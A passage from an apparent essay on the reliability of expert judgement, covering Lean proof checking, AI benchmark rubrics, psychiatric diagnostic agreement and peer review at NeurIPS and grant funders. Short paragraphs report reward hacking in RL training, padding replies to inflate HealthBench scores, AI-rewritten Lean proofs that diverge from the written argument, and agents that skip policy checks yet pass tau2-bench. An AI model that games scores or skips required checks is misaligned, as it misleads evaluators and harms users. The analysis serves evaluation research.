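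The largest such test concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that gives a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete proof in Lean, about 43.1 million lines long.

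The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, about one for every 440 pages of the original proof. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, proved it a different way.

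The experts were therefore right about the theorem but wrong about parts of the argument for it. This is encouraging for people who rely on expert consensus, because the experts reached a true conclusion through a body of work too long for any one person to check easily. But it also shows that specialists can leave a serious error in the published record of a famous result.

Neither lesson carries over easily to other fields. Mathematicians already shared a standard for a valid proof, and the computer tested only how well they had applied it. Experts who disagree about which research deserves funding may not share a standard, and nobody can write a standard for funding in Lean. The classification is also a single, famous result that other mathematicians had relied on for decades, so it is weak evidence of how often experts are right about less examined work. In other fields, computers can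 check parts of the work, such as the statistics in a proposal, and judges can assess the rest.

Even in mathematics, someone must judge whether the computer has checked the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although no one could prove it. An expert would notice the mistake quickly because the statement is two lines long, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The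 author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has a proof, presumably because an accidental misstatement would usually be false and so impossible to prove.

The checked statement may also be weaker than the advertised one. According to Xena, OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it.

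Checking a theorem also doesn't show that its written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, just as the classification held despite the faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. But it doesn't show how good the written explanation is, which is what a journal's reviewer would judge.

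### When a checkable measure misses the goal

A program can apply a measure without error and still reward the wrong thing. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward, calculated by a program, rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. Developers also use rubrics as training rewards, so a flaw in the criteria can affect how a model behaves as well as how it scores.

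The easiest way to inflate a HealthBench score is to write longer replies. A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria, and 39% of the criteria concern completeness. OpenAI acknowledges that long answers can raise scores without making a model safer or more useful. It now deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points to shorter replies at the same rate. By this estimate, 500 extra characters raise a score by almost as much as the 3.6 points by which GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant. Length doesn't explain that improvement, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote shorter replies and scored higher even before the adjustment.

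Length may also partly explain why physicians without AI assistance scored 13 out of 100 in the original HealthBench paper, while the models of April 2025 scored 49. A physician who gives a worried patient the two facts that matter most would lose points for the other criteria on the list. The length adjustment can't fully correct for this, because it takes as many points from a reply padded with generalities as from one whose extra paragraph contains a necessary warning.

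Scoring on customer service tasks has a similar weakness. tau2-bench's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one, which requires no judgement. Im cites a separate study of the airline tasks in which 8–17% of the agents' changes to data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. If an agent issues a refund without checking the customer's identity, and the customer happens to be genuine, the database will still be correct. An evaluator can find the missing check only by reading the conversation.

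## Does getting judges to agree make them right? Evidence from psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists turned to written criteria in the 1970s because they often disagreed about patients' diagnoses and had no laboratory test to show who was right. Researchers have since repeatedly measured how often two clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis. They have much less evidence on whether the diagnoses clinicians agree on are correct.

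### Disagreement before 1980

*The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) collects the early studies. In one, ten experienced psychiatrists diagnosed 91 cases, and a second opinion matched the first 57% of the time. In another, pairs of psychiatrists diagnosed 426 patients at a state hospital and agreed on the specific diagnosis in about half of the cases. *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962) found 54% agreement on 153 patients, rising to 81% where both psychiatrists said they were certain.

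In a further study, two psychiatrists interviewed each patient a few minutes apart, then met to work out the reasons for any disagreement. They blamed the diagnostic categories for 62.5% of disagreements, themselves for 32.5%, and changes in what the patient said or did for 5%. The result suggested that better definitions would improve agreement, although psychiatrists may find it easier to fault a classification than a colleague.

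The US–UK Diagnostic Project found that psychiatrists in New York and London meant different things by "schizophrenia." Cooper and colleagues published the results in 1972 as *Psychiatric Diagnosis in New York and London*. Hospital psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than those in London, but most of the difference disappeared when the project's own psychiatrists interviewed patients in both cities using the same structured interview and definitions. The project diagnosed depression or mania in many of the New York patients whose hospital diagnosis was schizophrenia.

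Two New York psychiatrists who had learned the same broad concept of schizophrenia could have agreed on every patient, so a study confined to New York would not have revealed the problem. The project's diagnoses were closer to those of the London doctors. This shows that the London doctors' concept of schizophrenia resembled the project's, but not that it was right.

The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss then applied kappa to six earlier studies. Their 1974 paper, *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, reported kappas from 0.10 to 0.90 across 18 diagnostic categories, with a mean of 0.52. They considered reliability satisfactory only for mental deficiency, alcoholism, and organic brain syndrome (mental disturbance caused by physical disease or damage). They called it "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the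 other categories.

Kirk and Kutchins (1994) object to these labels in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*. The ranges overlapped so much that a kappa of 0.60 could have fallen under any of the labels. Spitzer and Fleiss could equally have stressed that psychiatrists agreed more than chance would predict in every category. Kirk and Kutchins add that Spitzer was already developing a remedy and had a reason to make the problem sound serious. That is a reason to distrust the labels, but it doesn't change the kappas.

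### Written criteria and the DSM-III field trials

The first two editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) described each disorder briefly and in general terms. Spitzer and colleagues argued that the largest source of unreliability was that clinicians used different rules for including and excluding patients, and proposed printing one set of rules in the manual. They built on criteria that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had written for their own studies. The American Psychiatric Association adopted the proposal in the third edition (DSM-III), published in 1980.

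The criteria work much like a rubric. A simplified version of the rule for a major depressive episode requires two weeks of depressed mood or loss of pleasure, plus four symptoms from a list that includes weight loss, disturbed sleep, fatigue, guilt, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts. The clinician decides whether each symptom is present, and the rule turns those decisions into a diagnosis.

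To test the new manual, its developers asked clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague and independently diagnose the same several patients. The developers reported "far greater reliability" than with DSM-II. When the two clinicians interviewed patients separately, the overall kappa for the main group of disorders was 0.66.

Kirk and Kutchins found several weaknesses in this evidence. Six of the 13 kappas for one group of children's diagnoses were a perfect 1.0, but three of those six each rested on a single patient with the diagnosis. If the second clinician had disagreed about that child, kappa would have dropped from 1 to about 0. The trials also measured agreement on broad classes of disorder, so if one clinician diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one, they counted as agreeing perfectly on "personality disorder". No study had directly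 compared DSM-III with an earlier edition, so nobody could say how much of any improvement came from the criteria.

A stronger test followed in 1992, when some of the manual's developers examined a revised version, DSM-III-R. They trained experienced interviewers at six American sites and one German site, gave them a structured interview to follow, and reviewed recordings of their practice sessions. Pairs of interviewers then saw 592 people. The average kappa was 0.61 for psychiatric patients and 0.37 for people outside psychiatric care. The prevalence problem may explain part of the difference, since most disorders are rarer outside clinics.

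Kirk and Kutchins conclude that reliability had improved very little in three decades. Mean reliability was 0.52 in 1974, so an average of 0.61 after so much training is a modest gain. But they compare studies of different patients and categories, the same weakness they found in the developers' claims. The evidence up to 1994 doesn't establish whether written criteria greatly improved agreement.

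### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for the fifth edition were much more careful. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports the results. Seven centres tested adult diagnoses and four tested child and adolescent diagnoses. The sites included the Mayo Clinic, Stanford, two veterans' hospitals in Texas, and a psychiatric centre in Toronto. In all, 279 clinicians took part (Psychiatric News, 2012).

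The researchers assigned each patient at random to two clinicians who didn't know the patient's earlier diagnoses. Each clinician interviewed the patient separately, in their usual way, and then completed a computerised checklist of the criteria. The two interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, so most disorders would not have appeared or resolved in between. Patients with several disorders or an unclear condition stayed in the study.

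Rare diagnoses are a problem for any such trial, as the DSM-III results for children had shown. In the trials described in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013), each site oversampled patients with rarer conditions, and the analysis then weighted the results to match the clinic's normal mix of patients. Even so, eight diagnoses had too few patients for a precise estimate.

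Regier and colleagues used the intraclass kappa, a version that treats the two clinicians as interchangeable. The results for five well-known diagnoses were:

| Diagnosis | Kappa at each site | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression, adults | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Major depression, children and adolescents | 0.23, 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |
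| Schizophrenia | 0.39, 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.69 |

Kappa (κ) and the share of patients who receive a diagnosis (P) together give the probability that a second clinician will make that diagnosis. The probability is κ + P(1 − κ) if the first clinician made it and P(1 − κ) if the first did not. At the Houston site, kappa for major depression was 0.25 and P was 0.36, so the second clinician had a 52% chance of diagnosing depression if the first had diagnosed it and a 27% chance if the first had not. For PTSD at the same site, the figures were 82% and 13%.

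Both disorders had written criteria, and the same clinic tested both, so having written criteria can't explain the difference. Regier and colleagues point to patients with several conditions. Suppose one clinician finds that a veteran meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, an alcohol disorder and generalized anxiety, and records all four. A second clinician notices the same symptoms but records only PTSD, thinking it accounts for them all. The two agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses. Most of the Houston patients with any of these four disorders had more than one.

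The core criteria for depression had not changed from the previous edition, so the new edition did not cause the low figure. For generalized anxiety, the researchers tried both the old and the proposed criteria and got similar kappas. This suggests that ordinary clinicians had been disagreeing about these disorders for years.

The same criteria also produced very different levels of agreement at different sites. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. For a new diagnosis, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, it was 0.49 at a site where most of the children were inpatients, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites where most were outpatients. The inpatients may have had more severe symptoms, and staff could observe them for longer. A kappa reported for an AI evaluation rubric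 will therefore probably differ with other raters or other material.

### The quarrel over acceptable agreement

Of the 23 diagnoses with precise estimates, Regier and colleagues classed five as "very good" (0.60 to 0.79), nine as "good" (0.40 to 0.59), six as "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three as "unacceptable". David Kupfer, who led the work on DSM-5, told Psychiatric News that most diagnoses had shown good to very good reliability. By the published labels, 14 of the 23 did, but depression and generalized anxiety did not. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that critics singled out the 0.28 for major depression.

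The labels had caused an argument before the results came out. In January 2012, according to Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues on the DSM-5 team published their view that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

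Kraemer and colleagues argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately checked patients for anaemia by looking at the lining of their eyelids, kappas ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. Kappas were 0.39 to 0.43 for skin and soft-tissue infections and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examination findings.

Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott, who had worked on the earlier diagnostic criteria, replied that psychiatric researchers had long treated kappas below 0.4 as poor. DSM-III's overall figure of 0.66 showed that clinicians in ordinary practice could reach 0.6, so anything lower was a cause for concern. They also pointed out that the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own result poor. That study therefore doesn't support treating such a result as acceptable. A response in Psychiatric Times also accused the DSM-5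 team of "a drastic lowering of the bar".

Kraemer and colleagues replied that the DSM-III figure was probably too high. Clinicians in that trial chose which patients to include, the developers trusted each pair to work independently, and only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses had 25 or more cases. Kraemer and colleagues had the better argument on this point, because clinicians who choose the patients can leave out the confusing ones.

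They defended kappas from 0.2 to 0.4 less convincingly, saying that such values might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a small amount of random error can overwhelm a weak signal. That doesn't excuse the results for major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, because neither was rare in the trials. Between 19% and 37% of patients at the four adult sites received a diagnosis of major depression, and 20% received one of generalized anxiety disorder at the site that tested it.

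Whether a kappa is high enough depends on what the clinic will do with the diagnosis, so it can't be settled by a label. It is more useful to ask how many opinions would make the diagnosis dependable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two clinicians' diagnoses of PTSD gives a reliability of 0.80, but major depression would take 11 clinicians to reach the same figure. Regier and colleagues suggest that a single assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses.

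### One recording or two interviews

Much of the dispute is about how researchers test agreement. In one design, a second clinician watches or listens to the first clinician's interview and gives a separate diagnosis. In another, the second clinician conducts a new interview with the patient. In the DSM-III trials, two clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients, and many of the DSM-IV trials used videotaped interviews. The DSM-5 trials used only separate interviews. William Narrow, a research director at the American Psychiatric Association, told Psychiatric News that the design removed features "that would artificially increase reliability".

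*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) compared the two designs directly, using the DSM-IV criteria and a structured interview throughout. The mean kappa was 0.80 when a second clinician rated an audio recording (49 patients) and 0.47 when a second clinician interviewed the patient again (218 patients). The first figure resembled results from the DSM-IV field trials, and the second resembled those from DSM-5.

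Clinicians probably agree more when one listens to a recording of the other's interview because the recording fixes much of what can vary between interviews. The first interviewer has already chosen which answers to pursue and when to stop. In a structured interview, an interviewer who decides that a core symptom is absent can skip the questions that depend on it, which leaves the listener with no basis for a different diagnosis. Changes in the patients between interviews are a less likely explanation, because patients' own reports of their symptoms were very stable, and changes in those reports were unrelated to changes in diagnosis.

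The size of the effect probably varies. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that repeated a structured interview with the same people. The average kappa was 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders, so the 0.47 in *Method Matters* is lower than usual. The results differed greatly between studies, and neither sample size nor the time between interviews explained why.

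Giving judges the same material doesn't guarantee high agreement either. In one part of the DSM-III trials, clinicians diagnosed patients from written case summaries, and Kirk and Kutchins note that reliability was lower than in the trials with live patients. The summaries may have left out details that would have settled the diagnosis, or the clinicians in the live trials may have been less independent than they reported.

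AI evaluators commonly use the equivalent of a recording. They give several people or models the same transcript of a conversation and report how well these raters agree. Suppose an AI model interviews a woman about her low mood and never asks whether she has had periods of unusual energy. Because the transcript lacks this information, all ten raters who read it conclude that she has depression. In a second conversation, the model happens to ask, and she describes a week of barely sleeping without feeling tired, which suggests bipolar disorder.

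Suppose, for example, that half of the variation in severity ratings comes from real differences between patients, 30% from what happens to come up in a particular interview, and 20% from the rater.

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Two raters, same transcript: their correlation | 0.80 |
| Two raters, separate interviews: their correlation | 0.50 |
| Average of four raters on one transcript, as a measure of the patient | 0.59 |
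| Average of unlimited raters on one transcript, as a measure of the patient | 0.63 |
| Average of four interviews with one rater each, as a measure of the patient | 0.80 |

The first row gives no information about the patient's condition outside that interview. An evaluator with four raters would learn more by giving each one a fresh interview than by adding any number of raters to the single transcript.

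The same applies to evaluating a model. Every rater should read the same research proposal if they are deciding whether to fund it. But to judge whether a model writes good proposals, they should read several of its attempts, because otherwise they may only be agreeing about one that went unusually well or badly. HealthBench's physicians, for example, graded fixed replies, so their agreement does not show how consistently a model would handle the same patient in a new conversation.

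### Testing whether the categories are valid

Two clinicians who interview a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis may still be using a poor category. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which clinicians can measure reliably but which does not identify a single disease. If fever were itself a diagnosis, doctors with good thermometers would agree almost perfectly about who had it, but their patients would include people with malaria, influenza and pneumonia, who need different treatments.

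Following patients over time is one of five kinds of evidence that Robins and Guze proposed for showing that a diagnosis identifies a real disorder:

1. *Clinical description.* Patients share a recognisable pattern of symptoms and other features, such as age at onset.
2. *Laboratory studies.* They share a physical or psychological test result.
3. *Separation from other disorders.* The criteria exclude people who have something else.
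4. *Follow-up.* Patients' conditions develop in similar ways over time.
5. *Family studies.* The disorder is more common among patients' close relatives.

"Fever disorder" would fail the fourth step, because some patients would recover within days and others would get steadily worse. Robins and Guze applied their method to schizophrenia and concluded that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Researchers later added response to treatment as a test.

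The five do not include agreement between clinicians, but using them requires it. If clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, researchers can't assemble a group of patients to follow. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the trial results, calls reliability the first test of a diagnosis's validity.

Spitzer and Fleiss went further, writing that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". This is too strong unless reliability is zero. A single diagnosis can't correlate with an outcome more strongly than the square root of the diagnosis's reliability. In the DSM-5 trials, that limit was 0.53 for major depression and 0.82 for PTSD, so one clinician's diagnosis of depression could still predict something useful.

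A less reliable measure can be the better one. Suppose graders check whether research proposals justify their sample size, with a reliability of 0.95, and a perfectly consistent version of this check would correlate at 0.3 with later success. Suppose they also judge each proposal's importance, with a reliability of only 0.5, but the panel consensus on importance correlates at 0.8 with success. A single grader's judgment of sample size then correlates with success at 0.3 × √0.95, or 0.29, while the same grader's judgment of importance correlates at 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57. An evaluator who kept only the criteria with high agreement would discard the better predictor. Kraemer and colleagues made the related suggestion that greater validity might sometimes require slightly lower reliability.

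Psychiatry has had more success getting clinicians to agree on diagnoses than validating those diagnoses with the Robins–Guze tests. Regier and colleagues write that expert consensus has been the main support for the validity of psychiatric diagnoses since the 1970s, though research has increasingly added support. Where a diagnosis rests mainly on consensus, agreement between clinicians who learned to apply the experts' criteria shows mainly that the experts communicated their view clearly.

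*Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) argues that most or all psychiatric diagnoses are "open concepts", with fuzzy boundaries, lists of signs that can always grow, and an inner nature that nobody fully understands. On this view, the criteria for schizophrenia are signs of a supposed disorder, and treating them as the disorder itself assumes what research was meant to find out. Under the simplified depression rule above, two people could both qualify while sharing only fatigue and guilt. Clinicians might agree on both diagnoses, but that wouldn't show that the two people have the same condition.

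The overlap between disorders raises similar doubts. Patients often have more than one of depression, PTSD and generalized anxiety, which needs explaining if these are separate conditions. The overlap doesn't prove that the categories are wrong, since a person can have both diabetes and asthma. But DSM-III partly hid it by ranking diagnoses, so that one such as schizophrenia or major depression ruled out a lesser one such as generalized anxiety. Clinicians who had made the higher diagnosis didn't have to decide whether the lesser disorder was present, so the ranking probably also reduced disagreement. Later editions removed many of these exclusions because applying them discarded useful clinical information.

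Some researchers now prefer to measure dimensions such as anxiety or sleep disturbance in everyone, whatever their diagnosis. The US National Institute of Mental Health's Research Domain Criteria project looks for biological and symptomatic measures that apply across existing diagnostic categories. Defenders of the categories can reply that clinicians need to communicate and choose treatments now, and that shared definitions let researchers compare studies. These are good reasons to agree on definitions, but they don't show that the definitions match real disorders.

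### Scoring an AI model's diagnoses

What a high score for an AI model's psychiatric diagnoses can mean depends on the standard used to score them. If the standard is one clinician's routine diagnosis, the highest achievable agreement can be very low. Even if a model predicted exactly what share of clinicians would diagnose each patient with major depression, its predictions would have a correlation of only √0.25, or 0.50, with a single clinician's diagnoses at the Houston site. For PTSD, the correlation would be √0.69, or 0.83. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that the model was better at diagnosing PTSD, even though it had predicted the share of clinicians perfectly for both disorders.

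A structured interview is a better standard on average. Xie and colleagues describe such interviews as the accepted gold standard for classifying psychiatric disorders, but their pooled kappa for mental disorders implies a ceiling of about 0.81. The ceiling is 0.74 for psychoses without a major mood component (kappa 0.55) and 0.90 for opioid use disorders (kappa 0.81). These ceilings apply when the model's evidence is independent of the interview that set the standard. A model that reads a transcript of that interview can score higher by picking up on the interviewer's choices, such as which topics to pursue.

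Evaluators can also use written cases, where the writer picks a diagnosis first and then chooses symptoms to fit it. Each case has a definite answer, so a model could score 100%. But Aboraya and colleagues point out that most real patients do not fit the classic descriptions, and that removing unusual patients raises reliability. A high score shows that the model can apply the manual to patients who fit it, but not that the manual's categories are valid, because the writers used those categories to set the answers.

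### How to test an AI rubric

The developers of DSM-III never compared clinicians who used it with clinicians who used DSM-II on the same patients. Someone evaluating AI can easily make the equivalent comparison by giving the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups of experts, one that scores them with the rubric and one that gives only an overall score. This would show how much the rubric changes agreement. Having each model attempt every task several times would show how much of that agreement remains when the output is new.

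To test validity, the evaluator would choose an outcome before grading starts. For research proposals, this might be whether an independent team can reproduce the main result three years later. The funder would need to support some proposals at random as well as those that scored well. The evaluator could then check which group of judges' scores predicted the outcome better.

If the rubric makes graders agree more and their scores predict better, it has made them more accurate. If they agree more but their scores predict no better, or worse, they have learned a shared convention, as New York's psychiatrists had shared a concept of schizophrenia. Hardy and Kim's study of teaching shows that the second result is a real possibility.

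Such a test would be expensive. If the two groups graded different proposals, it would need outcomes for about 1,200 proposals under each method to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.4 with 80% power. It would usually need fewer if the same proposals were graded both ways.

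## Do experts share one standard? Evidence from peer review

Psychiatrists in the field trials worked from printed criteria. Scientists who review papers and grant proposals get looser instructions and must mostly decide for themselves what counts as original or important. When they disagree, they may be misapplying a shared standard or using different ones. Funders and conferences have sent the same work to separate groups of reviewers, so there is direct evidence of how much reviewers differ, but it is harder to establish why.

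### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. As its programme chairs in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two committees independently review about 10% of the submissions, chosen at random. They revisit this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat in 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a second copy of the paper existed.

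| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Kappa, from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

If new committees had repeated the NeurIPS reviews in 2014 or 2021, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rates, would have disagreed on 39% of papers in 2014 and 35% in 2021. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. The results hardly changed between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, although annual submissions grew more than fivefold.

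Even when the members of one committee agreed, the other committee could still decide differently. On 24 of the papers from 2021, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

Authors whose papers were duplicated knew about the experiment, and this may have affected the 2021 figures. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers who gave the higher scores. Another 118 papers, which authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, were counted as rejected by both committees. Without those 118, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

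### How reliable is one review?

*Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes and criticises an earlier rerun of peer review, which Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published in 1981. They sent new reviewers 150 US National Science Foundation proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which had been funded. The new reviews would have reversed 25% of the funding decisions. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the characteristics of the proposal and its investigator, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

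That 25% is similar to the NeurIPS result but represents better agreement. When half of the proposals win funding, coin tosses would reverse 50% of decisions, so a 25% reversal rate gives a kappa of 0.50. Harnad also objects to the word "reversed", because nobody made a second set of decisions. Cole and colleagues ranked the proposals by average score and counted those that moved between the top and bottom halves, whereas the foundation's programme directors had read the reviewers' comments as well as their scores.

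The correlations between the two groups' average scores allow a fairer comparison. If averages of k reviews correlate at R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a single review as R / (k − (k − 1)R).

| Rerun | Correlation between averages | Reviews in each average | Implied reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 1981 | 0.60 to 0.66 | about 4 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
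| NeurIPS, 2014 | 0.55 | at least 3 | 0.29 or less |
| NeurIPS, 2021 (scores before discussion) | 0.58 | about 4 | 0.25 |

Studies that compare individual reviewers give similar figures. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, and the mean kappa, from the studies that reported one, was 0.17. Studies with more manuscripts found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, with small studies getting published only if they find high agreement, so the true average may be lower. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-review reliabilities from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application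 to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

Cortes and Lawrence reach a higher figure for NeurIPS. They treat each score as the sum of three parts,

score = f + b + ε,

where f is the part that reviewers of the paper share, b is the reviewer's general strictness or leniency, and ε is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once strictness is removed, half of the variation is shared and half is individual, so one review has a reliability of 0.50.

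This is hard to reconcile with the experiment. With a reliability of 0.50, averages of three reviews would correlate at 0.75, and if scores follow a bell curve, each committee would accept about 62% of the papers the other accepted. The actual correlation of 0.55 implies about 49%, close to the observed overlap. Cortes and Lawrence attribute the shortfall to the small sample, but the 2021 experiment, with five times as many papers, found almost the same overlap.

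A likelier explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another. Huang (2026) points out this problem in *The Review Lottery*, which uses a similar model for reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. When reviewers discuss a paper and move their scores closer together, the model treats the resulting agreement as evidence that they saw the same quality in the paper. Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. Tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the method predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably too low.

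### Studies that include only good proposals

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports the most pessimistic result. In the study, 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and showed no agreement on their quality. But the NIH eventually funded all 25, as Hamilton (2018) explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. The study therefore couldn't show whether reviewers agree on which proposals are bad.

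Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that removing the weak proposals shrinks the differences between proposals, which lowers reliability even if reviewers judge as well as before. For example, if differences between proposals contribute a variance of 1 and reviewers a variance of 2 in a full set of proposals, reliability is 0.33. If a perfect screen then keeps only the best 18%, roughly the share that the NIH funds, the proposal variance falls to 0.21 while the reviewer variance stays at 2, so reliability drops to 0.21 / 2.21, or about 0.09.

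Real screening is imperfect. If the funder instead chose the 18% by averaging three ordinary reviews, some weaker proposals would get through, and the reliability would fall only to 0.21. That is still above 0.14, the highest value compatible with Pier and colleagues' data. The narrow range of quality therefore probably explains much of their result, but perhaps not all of it.

Erosheva and colleagues also analysed complete sets of submissions to the NIH and to a smaller biomedical programme, and reported reliabilities above 0.6, so grant review is not completely arbitrary. An average of three reviews reaches 0.6 when a single review has a reliability of 0.33.

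Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a somewhat wider range of proposals than Pier and colleagues. All 48 of their NIH proposals eventually won funding, but for half of them the 412 reviewers saw an earlier version that the NIH had turned down. With three reviewers per proposal, ratings of overall impact had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

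A narrow range of scores can also make reviewers look better than they are. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement on European Union research proposals, and suggests this may be partly because the submissions were of high quality. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree closely without distinguishing one from another. Among the funders Hesselberg and colleagues studied, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest reliability, because its scores fell in a narrow range.

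Discussion can also make experts seem to share a standard when they do not. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in simulated NIH panels with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers before they met. After discussion, when each panel had reached its own consensus, alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

### Do reviewers agree better on what to reject?

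At NeurIPS in 2021, the second committee confirmed 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances. Reviewers seem to recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones, but these two figures don't show it. If both committees accept a share p of papers and their kappa is κ, then

- the chance that the other committee rejects an accepted paper is (1 − p)(1 − κ), and
- the chance that it accepts a rejected paper is p(1 − κ).

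With p = 0.227 and κ = 0.345, these come to the observed 51% and 15%. The difference between the two comes entirely from the conference's selectivity. If NeurIPS accepted 77% of papers and kappa stayed the same, the second committee would confirm most of the acceptances and only half of the rejections.

Grant reviews show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Yet the reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications. They agreed not to fund these because the range of unfundable scores was wide enough to include both reviewers' scores.

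The highest honours at NeurIPS are a better test. One committee in each pair chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If scores were as noisy at the top as elsewhere, we would expect about seven. This suggests that reviewers find it harder to pick out the very best papers, though the numbers are small and the chairs who chose the papers also considered how many people would be interested.

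Reviewers may agree more on serious faults because an incorrect proof can be enough to reject a paper, while no single merit guarantees acceptance. Deciding whether a flaw is fatal still takes judgement, and in two cases in 2021 the committees disagreed about it.

### Different standards or missed flaws

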